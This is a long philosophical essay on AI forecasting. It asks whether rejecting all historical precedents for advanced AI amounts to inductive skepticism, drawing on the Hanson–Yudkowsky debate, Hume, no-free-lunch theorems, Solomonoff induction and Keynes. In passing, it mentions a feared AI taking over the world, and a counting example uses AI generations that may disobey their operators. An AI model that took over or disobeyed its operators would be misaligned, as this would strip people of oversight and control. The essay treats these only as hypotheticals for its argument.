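# Whether rejecting all precedents about AI collapses into inductive skepticism

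## What does it mean to reject every precedent for advanced AI?

People who forecast what advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will do usually start from a precedent, such as electricity, the industrial revolution, human evolution, or older prophecies of a transformed world. Others object that machines able to match or outdo human thought would be so unlike anything before them that no past case is a guide. Critics of this objection argue that any prediction about what nobody has yet observed assumes it will resemble, in some respect, what people have already observed. On their view, someone who rejects every resemblance has no basis for predicting anything about AI, including its dangers. The general form of this position is inductive skepticism, the view that no observation gives any reason to believe anything about unobserved cases.

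Induction is any inference whose conclusion goes beyond what its premises guarantee. In this debate, it mostly means reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. A precedent is a past case, or a class of past cases, that someone offers as evidence about what advanced AI will do or bring about. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly because electricity did is citing a precedent and arguing by analogy, which means inferring that two things that share some features probably share another. This is a whole-case comparison because it compares AI as a whole with electricity as a whole. Engineers who calculate a new chip's speed from the known behaviour of transistors also rely on the past, but on regularities in the chip's parts.

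Forecasters distinguish between the inside view and the outside view. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* uses the example of a team that has to design an academic curriculum. A forecaster who takes the inside view estimates how long the job will take from the details of the curriculum and its designers. One who takes the outside view looks at how long earlier teams took. Those teams form the reference class, the set of past cases from which the forecaster takes a frequency or an average.

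### The experiments behind the outside view

Psychological research already supported the outside view when it entered the AI debate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of self-improving AI, describes two of the experiments in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). In one, researchers asked a group of people to plan in detail where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping. On average, the group expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. A second group, asked only when they would finish, gave an average answer of four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In the other experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but finished 1 day before it. They also said they had finished similar work 1 day before the deadline in the past, so they could have predicted the result accurately from their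 own experience.

So past experience predicted better than plans did, and at least among the shoppers, those who pictured the details made worse forecasts. Enthusiasts concluded from such results that anyone facing a hard question should find a class of similar cases, take its average, and ignore all arguments about why this time is different. That is sound advice for students predicting when they will finish an essay, but it caused problems when people applied it to the future of AI.

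### Reference class tennis

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had the most elaborate outside view on offer. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described two million years of estimated world output as a few successive modes of exponential growth, and put the growth of animal brains in front of them for comparison. His preferred model gives these values:

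| Growth mode | Began to dominate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years |
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 4856 BC | 909 years |
| Industry | AD 2020 | 6.3 years |

The world economy actually doubles about every 15 years because, in the model, the slow change from farming to industry is still under way. Each mode doubled roughly 140 to 250 times as fast as its predecessor. If the next jump is the same size as one of these three, the model's industrial doubling time of 6.3 years would fall to 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. Yudkowsky reports this forecast as a doubling time of 1-2 weeks.

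The figure is less certain than it looks. Hanson also fitted the data with a plain sum of four exponentials, which did almost as well (an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%). With that fit, the same procedure puts the next doubling time at 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. The same data thus give estimates from less than three weeks to four years, depending on how Hanson divides history into modes. In the abstract of the later version, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 2000), he claims only that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century.

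The series became contentious because of how Hanson used it in 2008. In *Outside View of Singularity*, he widened the forecast to a doubling time of "a week to a month" and addressed a fear that Yudkowsky took very seriously, that one AI in somebody's basement might grow within weeks until it could take over the world. Hanson argued that early adopters of a new growth mode do gain an advantage, but that this advantage seems to have shrunk with each transition, partly because people have become better at sharing information and more dependent on one another. He therefore expected the next transition to bring only moderate inequality. He also told his readers to expect excuses, as in the dotcom years, about why the old rules did not apply this time. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, written for a general audience in IEEE Spectrum, he said more mildly that only fools would confidently expect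 all the patterns to continue, but that ignoring them seemed foolish to him too.

A LessWrong contributor who wrote as "taw" picked a different class and got a very different answer. According to Yudkowsky, taw argued that belief in a coming "singularity", the moment when machine intelligence takes off, belongs with all other beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil. Taw put the success rate of such beliefs at 0% and concluded that sensible people should dismiss this one too. The rate is that low largely because the class includes every prophet whose new world failed to come but excludes the new worlds, such as farming and industry, that on Hanson's account came with little warning.

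Yudkowsky called this sort of exchange "reference class tennis". To show how easy it is, he grouped self-improving AI with two earlier divides, between nonlife and life and between evolution's designs and human designs, and concluded that people who expect things to go on much as before will look absurdly timid. He then pointed out that no one can test any of these classes until it is too late. If a single AI shoots ahead, people will say that it resembled the origin of life. If growth speeds up across the whole economy, they will say that it resembled the invention of agriculture, and if nothing happens, they will compare the predictions to the apocalypse of Daniel. He preferred to avoid analogies and fall back on "causal reasoning in order to make weak, vague predictions".

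Yudkowsky's case against Hanson has two parts, and the first is stronger. He argues that the outside view works for homework because each new essay is much like the past ones, which are also much like one another, and roughly the same causes operate every time. Four growth modes spread over half a billion years are nothing like that. The homework experiments therefore cannot justify a rule that forecasters should take Hanson's number and ignore other arguments. This seems right, and it would be right even if Hanson's number were a good one. But it leaves open how much weight the four growth modes deserve as one piece of evidence among several. On that question, Yudkowsky offers little more than his sense that the differences are too large.

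Hanson protested in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion. He described the inside and outside views as the ends of a continuum and said the real question was how well grounded a forecaster's concepts are. He asked Yudkowsky to look at the track record of people who had reasoned with concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving". He had already made the better point in *Parsing The Parable* (2008). When a subject is highly uncertain, people disagree more about which cases to compare, which makes outside views less valuable, and about which causes matter, which makes inside views less valuable too, so uncertainty alone doesn't favour either view.

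### The same quarrel in 2025

The argument has since moved from blogs into academic writing. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that informed people disagree about whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses humans across a range of tasks, will transform society because they hold rival views of history. "Transformationalists" expect the long acceleration of technology to continue, while "skeptics" doubt it. The boldest transformationalist, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, draws an exponential curve from the Big Bang through the first brains to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the 2040s. Some skeptics, such as the forecaster Theodore Modis, fit the same sort of long record with S-curves, which climb steeply and then level off. Others, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can usefully predict technology that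 far ahead.

Fisher and Severini trace the split to three questions: whether intelligence without biology is possible, over what span of time technological prediction makes sense, and whether innovation will accelerate, hold steady or stagnate. They hold that the answers are "not liable to scientific proof". That goes somewhat further than their own material supports, because some of the historical models they describe produced forecasts that anyone can check. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams started from the doubling rate of coal extraction and predicted that the curve of technological progress would reach infinity by 2025 at the latest. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at around 72%, though he called the forecast notional. Adoption in the United States is now near 92%. Such misses show that a person can lose confidence in a precedent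 for ordinary empirical reasons without rejecting all precedents, though they don't settle which view of history is right.

Fisher and Severini's account also shows that most people in the dispute consult the past but disagree about what to conclude from it. Kurzweil and Modis both examine it at great length and arrive at different curves.

Even arguments that reject precedents for AI tend to rely on other precedents. *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class*, a LessWrong post from August 2025, argues that AI has made the base rates people use to judge their own prospects unreliable. The typical founder or doctoral student in 2015 had no AI assistants, so the post treats failure rates from that time as outdated and urges readers to raise their ambitions while the chance lasts. One mathematics researcher replied that AI tools sped up their work by 1.25 times at best. The post compares the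 old base rates to travel times from the age of horses, but it ends by recommending another reference class, the experience of people who lived through the invention of writing, the industrial revolution and the rise of computers.

### How much of the past to reject

"There is no precedent for this" can mean several things, which differ greatly in how much evidence they allow. Narrow rejection excludes only whole-case comparisons. Broad rejection excludes all evidence from outside AI. Total rejection excludes every inference from the past to advanced AI, including inferences from earlier AI systems.

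Yudkowsky's rejection of precedents is narrow, though his language sometimes suggests more, and he uses a good deal of evidence about things other than AI. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), part of a mailing-list exchange with Hanson, he wrote that no past situation was similar enough to permit an outside view of when AI will arrive, and that anyone who put a date on it was "screwed". In *The Weak Inside View* (2008), he did not object to extending Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power for a given price, from 2008 to 2015, but he objected to extending it past the arrival of superhuman machines. Human engineers are among the causes of Moore's Law, and a trend gives poor guidance once its causes change. From the same facts, he predicted that minds running a million times faster would speed up technical progress. In *The Outside View's Domain* (2008), a dialogue with Plato,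 one of his characters grants that engineers trust each screw to behave as it always has.

Hanson's answer in the 2005 exchange applies to claims of uniqueness in general. He suggested taking all the occasions on which somebody predicted an event and said that nothing else was similar to it, and counting how often the event happened. Those predictions would then be precedents for the claim to have none, though Hanson offered no count. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had made up the class with an answer already in mind, and asked why one shouldn't equally use predictions by people whose names end in "N". Yudkowsky had a point, since nobody keeps a register of predictions of supposedly unique events, and whoever compiles one must decide what belongs in it.

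Broad rejection is harder to find, and none of the writers above holds this view. A forecaster who did might plot the test scores of successive AI models, extend the line, and ignore economics, evolution and the history of other machines. Even this forecaster would not reject every precedent, because extending the line treats past AI systems as precedents for future ones. The forecaster would need some reason to think that today's models resemble future ones more closely than anything else does.

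Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who made the singularity famous, comes closest to rejecting every precedent. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, he wrote of "a throwing away of all the previous rules". The *FAI FAQ draft*, an introduction to the subject on LessWrong, explains his idea as an event horizon: after superintelligence arrives, things become too strange for human minds to model. Taken literally, that would rule out every forecast of what happens afterwards. Yet Vinge conveyed the size of the change by comparing the new era's relation to the human past with humans' relation to the lower animals. He also forecast the arrival itself. According to Fisher and Severini, he expected it partly because technology had been accelerating and partly because people would stop at nothing to get superintelligent machines before their rivals did. Both reasons are inferences from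 the past. Boden's kind of skeptic does not reject every precedent either, since someone who doubts long-run predictions can still make predictions over a few years.

None of these writers defends rejecting every precedent. People seem to take that position inadvertently, usually while dismissing someone else's comparison.

### The collapse argument

The argument that rejecting all precedents collapses into inductive skepticism runs as follows.

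1. A prediction about something unobserved gives a reason for belief only on the assumption that the thing resembles, in some respect, what people have observed.
2. Whoever rejects all precedents for advanced AI denies that it resembles observed things in any respect that could support a prediction.
3. So whoever rejects all precedents has no reason to believe any prediction about advanced AI.

Rejecting every precedent leaves no basis for predicting that AI will kill everyone, that it will raise productivity by a few per cent, or that the outcome will fall somewhere in between. Some critics go further. They argue that advanced AI will differ from every past case, but so will tomorrow's sunrise, if only in its date. If being different is enough to disqualify the past as evidence, the rejecter should give up predictions about everything, not only about AI.

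The three steps look strong against someone who openly rejects every inference from the past, but Yudkowsky can deny that the second describes him. A critic then has to show that people who give up whole-case comparisons have no principled reason to keep any other inference from the past. That claim needs most of the philosophical argument.

The claim that every prediction assumes the future will resemble the past goes back to David Hume in the eighteenth century, and it fails if any prediction can be made without that assumption. Whether someone who rejects every precedent for advanced AI has also denied every useful resemblance depends on several things. If all inductive inference is a form of analogy, refusing to reason by analogy means refusing induction. If the facts of each domain determine which inferences are good there, as the philosopher John Norton holds, a person might reject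 one precedent and accept another. Nelson Goodman's work raises the question of which features of past cases can be projected onto new ones. Yudkowsky's own answer is to reason from mechanisms, which helps him only if he can do that without relying on precedents. There may also be a more general principle for rejecting precedents selectively.

The further step, from AI to everything, depends on the rejecter's reasons. If those reasons rest on past experience, they may undermine themselves. They may also count equally against other beliefs that the rejecter doesn't intend to give up. Finally, someone could accept all three steps and still make forecasts. The twentieth-century philosopher Hans Reichenbach defended induction as the best policy available to people who have no assurance that it will work. If he was right, acting on a forecast about AI may be rational even without reasons to believe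 it.

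## Does every prediction assume that the future resembles the past?

The first step of the collapse argument is that every prediction assumes some resemblance to observed cases. This comes from Hume's *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He gave a shorter version nine years later in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*. In both, he takes it for granted that people draw conclusions about things they have not seen, and he looks for the reasoning that leads them to those conclusions.

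### The missing premise

Hume gives the example of bread. If bread that looks a certain way has always nourished someone, they expect the next loaf that looks the same to nourish them too. Hume points out that the claim about bread they have already eaten is different from the claim about other bread, and that a person could accept the first and deny the second without contradiction. If reasoning leads from the first to the second, it needs a further premise to connect them, which he calls a "medium".

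In the *Treatise*, Hume says the premise would have to be that unobserved instances must resemble observed ones and that the course of nature stays the same. Philosophers now call this the uniformity principle. Hume then asks what reason anyone has to believe it. He divides all reasoning into two kinds and considers whether each could support the principle.

Demonstrative reasoning, the kind used in geometry, proves a claim by showing that its denial is a contradiction. It cannot prove the uniformity principle, because anyone can conceive of nature changing, and there is no contradiction in that idea. Hume imagines something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt or feels like fire, and trees that flourish in December and decay in May.

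The alternative is what he calls probable reasoning, which draws on experience. Someone reasoning this way would argue that nature will continue to be uniform because it has been uniform so far. But this inference goes from observed cases to unobserved ones, so it relies on the uniformity principle and cannot be a reason to believe that principle.

Hume grants, for the sake of argument, that bread nourished people in the past because it had a power to nourish. He argues that this still doesn't show that the next loaf will nourish them. Experience shows that a particular loaf had the power at a particular time, but people can observe only the colour and texture of the next loaf. They need a reason to think that the power still goes with that appearance. If they answer that it always has, Hume can ask again why the past is a guide to the future, and he can repeat the question whenever they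 give that answer.

Some philosophers accept that defending induction by its past success is circular, but deny that this ruins the defence. *The Problem of Induction*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that the argument does not include its conclusion among its premises, but uses a rule to show that the same rule is reliable. Logic is in a similar position, since nobody can defend its basic rules to a person who refuses to use them. However, bad rules can pass the same test. Someone who always expects the reverse of what they have observed will have been wrong most of the time, and by that rule should expect to be right from now on. Defenders of the circular argument concede that it would not convert this person or a skeptic. They value it as a check that people's beliefs about induction are consistent with their use of it, which is useful but does not provide the reason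 to trust induction that Hume asked for.

### Unjustified does not mean unreliable

None of this shows that predictions from experience tend to fail. Hume says that only "a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience. He thinks people trust it out of custom, the habit of expecting heat from a flame because they have always found the two together. People become confident only after many similar cases, even though the later cases contain nothing new. If they were reasoning, he argues, one case would have been enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he even thought that this instinct may go wrong less often than slow, deliberate reasoning would.

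A thermometer can be accurate even if its owner can't prove it, and induction could be reliable in the same way. The claim that past trends mislead people about AI is a claim about reliability, and Hume's argument doesn't support it. His argument applies equally to every inductive inference, so it can't show that a forecast about AI is on weaker ground than a forecast about bread.

Scholars disagree about how skeptical Hume meant to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Don Garrett and David Owen read him as making a psychological claim, that reasoning does not produce our inductive beliefs. It follows that these beliefs are unjustified only if an inference needs a chain of reasoning to justify it, which most readers have assumed Hume would accept. *Our Historical Debts to Hume's Argument for Scepticism* objects that his true premises establish only fallibilism, the view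 that an inductive inference can always lead from true premises to a false conclusion. This understates Hume's circularity objection, which he directs at arguments that claim only to make uniformity probable. He complains that they assume what they set out to support, which would be a fault even in an argument that did not claim certainty.

Most of this dispute doesn't affect the collapse argument, which requires only the earlier claim that inductive inferences depend on the uniformity principle. If they do, a person who denies the principle has given up those inferences. Critics of AI exceptionalism who use the argument don't need to show that the principle lacks support, and would prefer that it had some. The claim of dependence is therefore the place to look for a weakness in their argument.

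### One assumption or many?

The uniformity principle is hard to state in a form that is both true and useful. It is false if it means that the future resembles the past in every respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has been under 40 on every birthday so far. That record is no reason to expect them to be under 40 on the next one. A weaker version, that the future resembles the past in some respects, is true but supports no particular prediction. Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue" makes this difficulty more acute.

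The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in 1988 that Hume had made a mistake in logic here, and Samir Okasha took up the charge in *Does Hume's Argument Against Induction Rest On a Quantifier-Shift Fallacy?* The alleged mistake is to pass from the first of these statements to the second:

- For every inductive inference, there is some assumption on which it depends.
- There is some assumption on which every inductive inference depends.

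Even if every prediction relies on some assumption, there need not be a single assumption that all predictions share. Someone who expects bread to nourish them assumes something about flour and digestion, while an astronomer who predicts an eclipse assumes something about the motion of the moon, and neither needs the other's assumption.

If this is right, Hume's circle becomes a regress. A person who wants to support the assumption about bread can appeal to other observations, which bear on bread only given a different assumption, and so on. They never have to assume what they are trying to support, but they never finish supporting it either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a range of opinions on whether this is progress. Sober himself thought that the skeptical conclusion largely survives. Okasha suggested that an infinite regress may be less bad than a vicious circle, and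 John Norton holds that the regress ends harmlessly. A technical objection is that escaping the circle also requires inductive inferences to have no common rule. Okasha's model of rule-free induction is Bayesian reasoning, in which people start with probabilities and update them on the evidence, but everyone who reasons that way uses the same rule for updating.

The justification of induction may be no better off, then, but the collapse argument changes considerably. Its opening claim can mean that all predictions rest on one general resemblance between the observed and the unobserved. On that reading the critic's argument succeeds, because anyone who denies that AI resembles the past removes the only support a forecast about AI could have. The claim can also mean that each prediction rests on some resemblance, possibly a different one each time. This reading is far more plausible, but it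 helps the critic much less, because a person who denies one resemblance loses only the predictions that rest on it.

Yudkowsky, for instance, denies that self-improving AI resembles the growth modes in Hanson's series, so he can't use Hanson's doubling time. His own forecast, that minds running a million times faster would speed up technical progress, depends on a different assumption about how the future resembles the past, roughly that research goes faster when the researchers think faster. He can keep that assumption while denying the resemblance to Hanson's growth modes. A critic may still be able to show that he has no good reason for treating the two cases differently, but that requires examining both cases, not just pointing out that he has rejected a precedent.

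### Counting the possibilities

Even if no single assumption supports every prediction, each prediction still needs some assumption, including those made by a computer that learns directly from data. A family of results in machine learning, the no-free-lunch theorems, shows this. David Wolpert published the best-known versions in the 1990s, and *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives one that needs only counting.

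Suppose that an AI system will go through ten generations. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, functions that assign each generation a 1 (it follows its operators' instructions) or a 0 (it does not). If the first seven generations have all been observed to follow instructions, 2³, or 8, of these functions fit the observations. They differ in the values they assign to the last three generations: 111, 110, 101, 011, 100, 010, 001 and 000. For each of those generations, four functions assign a 1 and four assign a 0, and this would be true whatever the first seven had done. In general, with *n* inputs, *k* possible outputs and *m* observed inputs, *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the observations, and they divide equally among the possible outputs at each unobserved input.

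Someone who began by treating all 1,024 functions as equally likely would therefore give the eighth generation an even chance after seven perfect results, the same as before any results were in. The remaining three generations can turn out in eight ways. A forecaster who always expects more of the same gets all three right in one of these, two right in three, one right in three, and none right in one, for an average of one and a half. A forecaster who expects all three to disobey gets the same average.

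The count shows only that the observations alone give no reason to prefer one continuation over another. It doesn't follow that the eighth generation has an even chance of disobeying. That would require treating all the functions as equally likely, which means believing that each generation's behaviour is like a separate toss of a fair coin. This is a strong belief and probably a silly one. A forecaster who favours one continuation has brought a preference to the data, and machine-learning researchers call this preference an inductive bias.

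A general belief in uniformity would not be enough of a preference. Probability theorists have a precise condition, exchangeability, on which the order of the observations makes no difference to their probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a natural way to formalise Hume's assumption that the past resembles the future. But the coin-tosser satisfies this condition perfectly and still learns nothing. To learn, a forecaster has to assume something more definite. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap studied a family of rules that do learn. With two possible outcomes, they put the probability of a further success at

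(successes so far + *c*) / (trials so far + 2*c*),

where *c* is a positive number that the forecaster chooses. After seven successes in seven trials, a forecaster with *c* = 1 puts the chance of an eighth at 8/9. One with *c* = 100 puts it at 107/207, or about 52%. The larger *c* is, the more slowly the forecaster moves away from even odds. Both forecasters think that the past is a guide to the future, and they have seen the same evidence. They disagree because they made different assumptions about how much seven cases can show.

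Forecasters who have worked on many problems know what tends to succeed, but Ebtekar and colleagues prove that learning from experience which assumptions to make also requires an assumption. A learner might have met a hundred functions like the one above and know every value of each. The next function could still be any of the 1,024, and each choice is compatible with the first hundred in equally many ways. To learn anything from the earlier problems, the learner has to assume that problems resemble one another in some particular way.

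Even evolution may not be an exception, though it produced good learners from ancestors that knew nothing. Ebtekar and colleagues test this with a toy population in which each creature computes some function from 19 possible inputs to 19 possible outputs. The creatures receive one input each day, and only those that return it unchanged survive. If the inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors handle those numbers correctly. But if the population began with every possible function in equal numbers, only 1 in 19 of those survivors will survive a new number on the fourth day, which is no better than chance. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that real evolution can do better because molecules form simple mechanisms more often than complicated ones, which biased the starting population before selection began.

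Two other recent works reach similar conclusions. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) calls it a basic lesson of machine learning that every learning algorithm depends on restrictive assumptions, which help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others. In *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, Fauriat (2026) argues that no higher-level procedure for choosing assumptions can end the regress, because the procedure has assumptions of its own. The paper is a review that adds no proof, and Fauriat says a language model generated its prose. It is useful in practice for its point that a model's error bars don't account for whatever the model leaves out. Bertrand Russell's turkey, for example, is fed every morning and is most confident of being fed again on the day before it is killed for the holiday.

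These results don't help someone who wants to dismiss precedents for AI in particular. They describe a learner who begins with no assumptions, and every forecaster has some. Mathematicians can often prove that a method will perform well if certain assumptions hold, and past evidence can then strongly support a forecast.

### Can a preference for simplicity do the job?

The assumption that we should prefer simpler explanations looks less arbitrary than others. Suppose that a function turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would guess that it leaves every number unchanged, and so turns 0 into 0. Ebtekar and colleagues offer a rival, *x*³ − 4*x*² − 6*x* + 9, in an arithmetic that starts again from 0 after 18. It gives the same three results but turns 0 into 9. The obvious reason to prefer the first function is that it is simpler.

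In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a general method of prediction based on this preference. It treats every computer program that could generate the data as a hypothesis and halves a program's weight for each extra binary digit of length. As observations come in, programs that predicted them well gain weight relative to the others. The forecast is a weighted average of what all the programs predict.

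The method has a strong guarantee, which Sterkenburg states for any weighted mixture of predictors. Predictors receive penalty points, with more points the less probability they gave to what actually happened. An even guess between two outcomes adds one point. If a predictor has a starting weight of *w*, the mixture's total never exceeds that predictor's by more than −log₂ *w* points. For a weight of 1/1,024, that is ten points, the penalty for ten coin-flip guesses, however long the sequence runs and whatever it contains. Given enough time, it seems, the mixture will do almost as well as the best program, without anyone having to know in advance which program that is. Some of the method's advocates believe that this solves Hume's problem.

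Sterkenburg doubts it, because a mixture of programs can learn only patterns that a computer could generate, and the claim that nature produces no others is an assumption about the world. He quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked that nature, as far as he knows, is not under the same computing restrictions as statisticians. One could make a more modest claim, in the spirit of Reichenbach's defence of induction, that the mixture succeeds wherever any usable method would, but the mixture itself is not usable because no computer can carry it out.

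Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that this problem has no technical fix. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence step by step, always choosing a next outcome to which the predictor gave a probability of no more than a half. A computer could produce this sequence because it follows a definite rule, but the predictor never learns it. So no method that a computer can run will learn every pattern that a computer can generate. The mathematician Leonid Levin gave Solomonoff's proposal a more careful form that was meant to avoid this result, but Sterkenburg concludes that a generalised version of Putnam's argument defeats that form too.

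A further objection, which matters more for forecasts about AI, is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In ordinary notation, "*x*" is shorter than the cubic formula, but in a language with a single symbol for the cubic and none for leaving a number unchanged, the cubic could be shorter. Ebtekar and colleagues, who defend a version of Solomonoff's method, admit that any set of starting probabilities counts as a preference for simplicity in some code, and that a suitable choice of language can distribute Solomonoff's weights in any way over sequences of a given length. The choice of language matters less as data accumulate, because translating a program into another language adds at most a fixed length. But forecasters of the first superhuman AI have no record of such machines to learn from, so the choice may determine their forecast.

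They respond by giving up on absolute simplicity. Following the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, they prefer accessible hypotheses, which are those someone can specify quickly using all the information they already have. A rival can then do better only to the extent that it already contains information about the outcome. Someone who had next year's sports results would win every bet, but nobody can get those results, so a forecaster cannot be faulted for doing worse.

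This is a good answer to the charge that the choice of language is arbitrary, but it does not remove the need for an assumption. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that any method that makes meaningful predictions begins with a bias that did not come from the data. Their theorem also concerns how a forecaster compares with rivals, and all of them may predict badly. Still, this answer makes it harder to reject all evidence from outside AI. The information that people already have includes economic history and evolutionary biology, and a forecaster who starts from all of it has no reason to exclude those subjects in advance.

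### What every prediction needs

The counting argument shows that observations support a prediction only when combined with some substantive assumption. It does not show that this assumption must be a general uniformity of nature, and exchangeability, one exact version of general uniformity, is too weak to support a prediction by itself. The argument also does not show that the assumption must concern the past. Someone could assume that the eighth generation of AI will disobey its operators, and the prediction would follow immediately.

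Critics who want to explain what is wrong with that need another of Hume's claims, that people learn what causes what only from experience. Hume says that Adam, even with perfect powers of reason, could not have inferred from the clearness of water that it would drown him. If Hume is right, someone who rejects every inference from the past can still make predictions about AI but has no reason to believe them. They may answer that everyone's assumptions lack support if traced back far enough. The no-free-lunch results support this answer, but it applies equally to predictions about bread and predictions about AI.

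## Is all inductive inference a form of analogy?

Someone who says that AI has no precedent is usually rejecting a comparison, such as the one with electricity. Critics who accuse that person of giving up induction need a premise that links rejecting comparisons to rejecting induction. The obvious candidate is that all induction is a form of analogy. If it is, a person who won't reason by analogy can't have reasons for any prediction.

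### The case that it is

Hume, in *Of the Reason of Animals*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), wrote that all reasoning about matters of fact rests on "a species of Analogy". He meant that people expect similar causes to have similar effects, and that closer similarity makes the inference stronger. Nobody doubts that a new piece of iron will be heavy, because it is just like all the others. Proof that blood circulates in a frog is a weaker but still good argument that it circulates in every animal. Hume treated these inferences as differing only in degree, with no point at which analogy stops and induction proper begins. He used such an analogy himself when he took the fact that dogs and horses learn from experience, plainly without philosophical arguments, as evidence that people don't need such arguments either.

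In *A System of Logic* (1843), the philosopher John Stuart Mill reduced analogy to a formula: two things resemble each other in one or more respects, something is true of one, so it is true of the other. He pointed out that this formula fits every inference from experience, including the most rigorous. In a rigorous induction, someone has compared enough cases to show that the shared properties always go together with the predicted one. In what people ordinarily call an analogy, that connection is possible but hasn't been shown.

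Mill's example was whether the moon has inhabitants. Like the earth, it is solid and nearly spherical, seems to have had volcanoes, and gets about as much light and heat from the sun. If nobody knew anything else, these resemblances would make life there a little more likely. But life on earth needs air and water, and the moon has no proper atmosphere and, astronomers concluded, no water. Mill argued that the resemblances then count against life there. Life on the moon would have to depend on quite different causes from life on earth, and the more the moon is like the earth in other respects, the less reason there is to expect such causes.

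He was less convincing when he tried to put numbers on this. He suggested that if a thing agrees with another in nine out of ten known properties, the odds are nine to one that it shares any further property that depends on them. But nobody can count properties without first deciding how to divide them up, and in the case of the moon, the lack of air and water outweighs everything else. It is harder to say which resemblances are relevant. Mary Hesse and Paul Bartha later proposed general tests for relevance, while Norton holds that only the facts of each domain can settle it.

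### Why varied cases count for more

John Maynard Keynes gave a more exact account in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). He agreed with Hume that every inductive argument rests on "some element of analogy", since the instances of a generalisation are alike at least in being instances of it. But he thought Hume had missed what makes such arguments strong.

Hume asked how a hundred identical cases, such as eggs that all look the same, could support a conclusion that one case does not. Keynes replied that they couldn't if they were identical. A better test would have used eggs from different places and seasons, and might have shown that some eggs taste bad even though they look like good ones.

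Keynes called the features that a set of cases share their positive analogy, and the features in which they differ their negative analogy. A generalisation connects some of the shared features, here the look of an egg and its taste, and treats the other shared features as unimportant. But one of those other features may be responsible for the result. If every egg so far came from the same farm in winter, the farm or the cold may explain why they all tasted good. New cases help by reducing the number of such features that all the cases share, so one very different case can help more than many similar ones.

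His formula shows how much this matters. Suppose that a generalisation starts with probability *p*, and that *q* is the probability of seeing the same favourable cases if the generalisation is false. After those cases, its probability is

*p* / (*p* + *q*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose *p* is 10%. If five cases are so varied that each had an even chance of being unfavourable if the generalisation were false, *q* is 1/32 and the probability rises to 78%. If the five are near-copies of an earlier case, each 99% likely to be favourable even if the generalisation were false, *q* is about 0.95 and the probability rises only to 10.5%. Under the formula, no number of cases can raise a starting probability of zero. Keynes thought that a starting probability above zero required some likelihood that the features of things come in a limited number of groups, and he admitted that he could give no conclusive reason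 to believe this.

Keynes's analysis gives a better objection to Hanson's growth forecast than Yudkowsky's remark that the differences are too large. Animal brains, hunting, farming and industry share many features that Hanson treats as unimportant in his forecast. In all of them, for instance, thinking took place in living brains, at the speed of nerve cells. Advanced AI would not share this feature. If the size of the earlier jumps depended on it, they are no guide to the next one, and a hundred more examples of growth run by living brains would not help. The same objection applies to the forecast that AI will spread slowly because electricity, telephones and cars did. None of those technologies could help install itself, and anyone making that forecast has to assume that this made no difference.

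Keynes also considered a difference found in every prediction, which is that the observed cases are all in the past and the predicted case is not. He answered that we judge directly that mere position in time and space can't cause anything else, and he took the uniformity of nature to amount to no more than this. He conceded that it is hard to see how experience could support this judgement, and warned against making such judgements freely.

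If Keynes is right, the collapse argument faces a problem when it extends from AI to all induction. The extension relies on the point that tomorrow's sunrise also differs from every past one, if only in its date. But a date isn't a cause, whereas the ways in which advanced AI would differ from earlier machines may well be causes. It is therefore not arbitrary to ignore a difference in date but worry about a difference in what does the thinking.

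### Predictions without a similar case

Some successful predictions don't seem to start from a similar case at all. Before October 1957 nobody had put anything into orbit, but physicists could already calculate how long an orbit would take. For objects circling the earth, the square of the time taken is proportional to the cube of the distance from the earth's centre. The moon is about 384,400 km away and takes 27.3 days. A satellite 300 km up is about 6,680 km from the centre, so it should take

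27.3 × (6,680 / 384,400)^1.5 days,

or about 90 minutes, which is what satellites at that height do take.

This is an inference from a law to an instance without precedent. A defender of Hume can correctly reply that the calculation uses the moon, and that the law itself came from observing the moon and the planets. But the moon resembles an artificial satellite only in moving freely under the earth's gravity, and differs from one in size, age, material and origin. The things most like the first artificial satellite overall were other metal spheres and radio transmitters. None of them had ever orbited anything, so someone predicting from overall resemblance would have expected the satellite not to orbit either.

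Keynes wrote that navigators' tables confirmed the predictions of Newton's theory thousands of times a day, but that much of the theory's strength came from how widely the circumstances of those successes differed.

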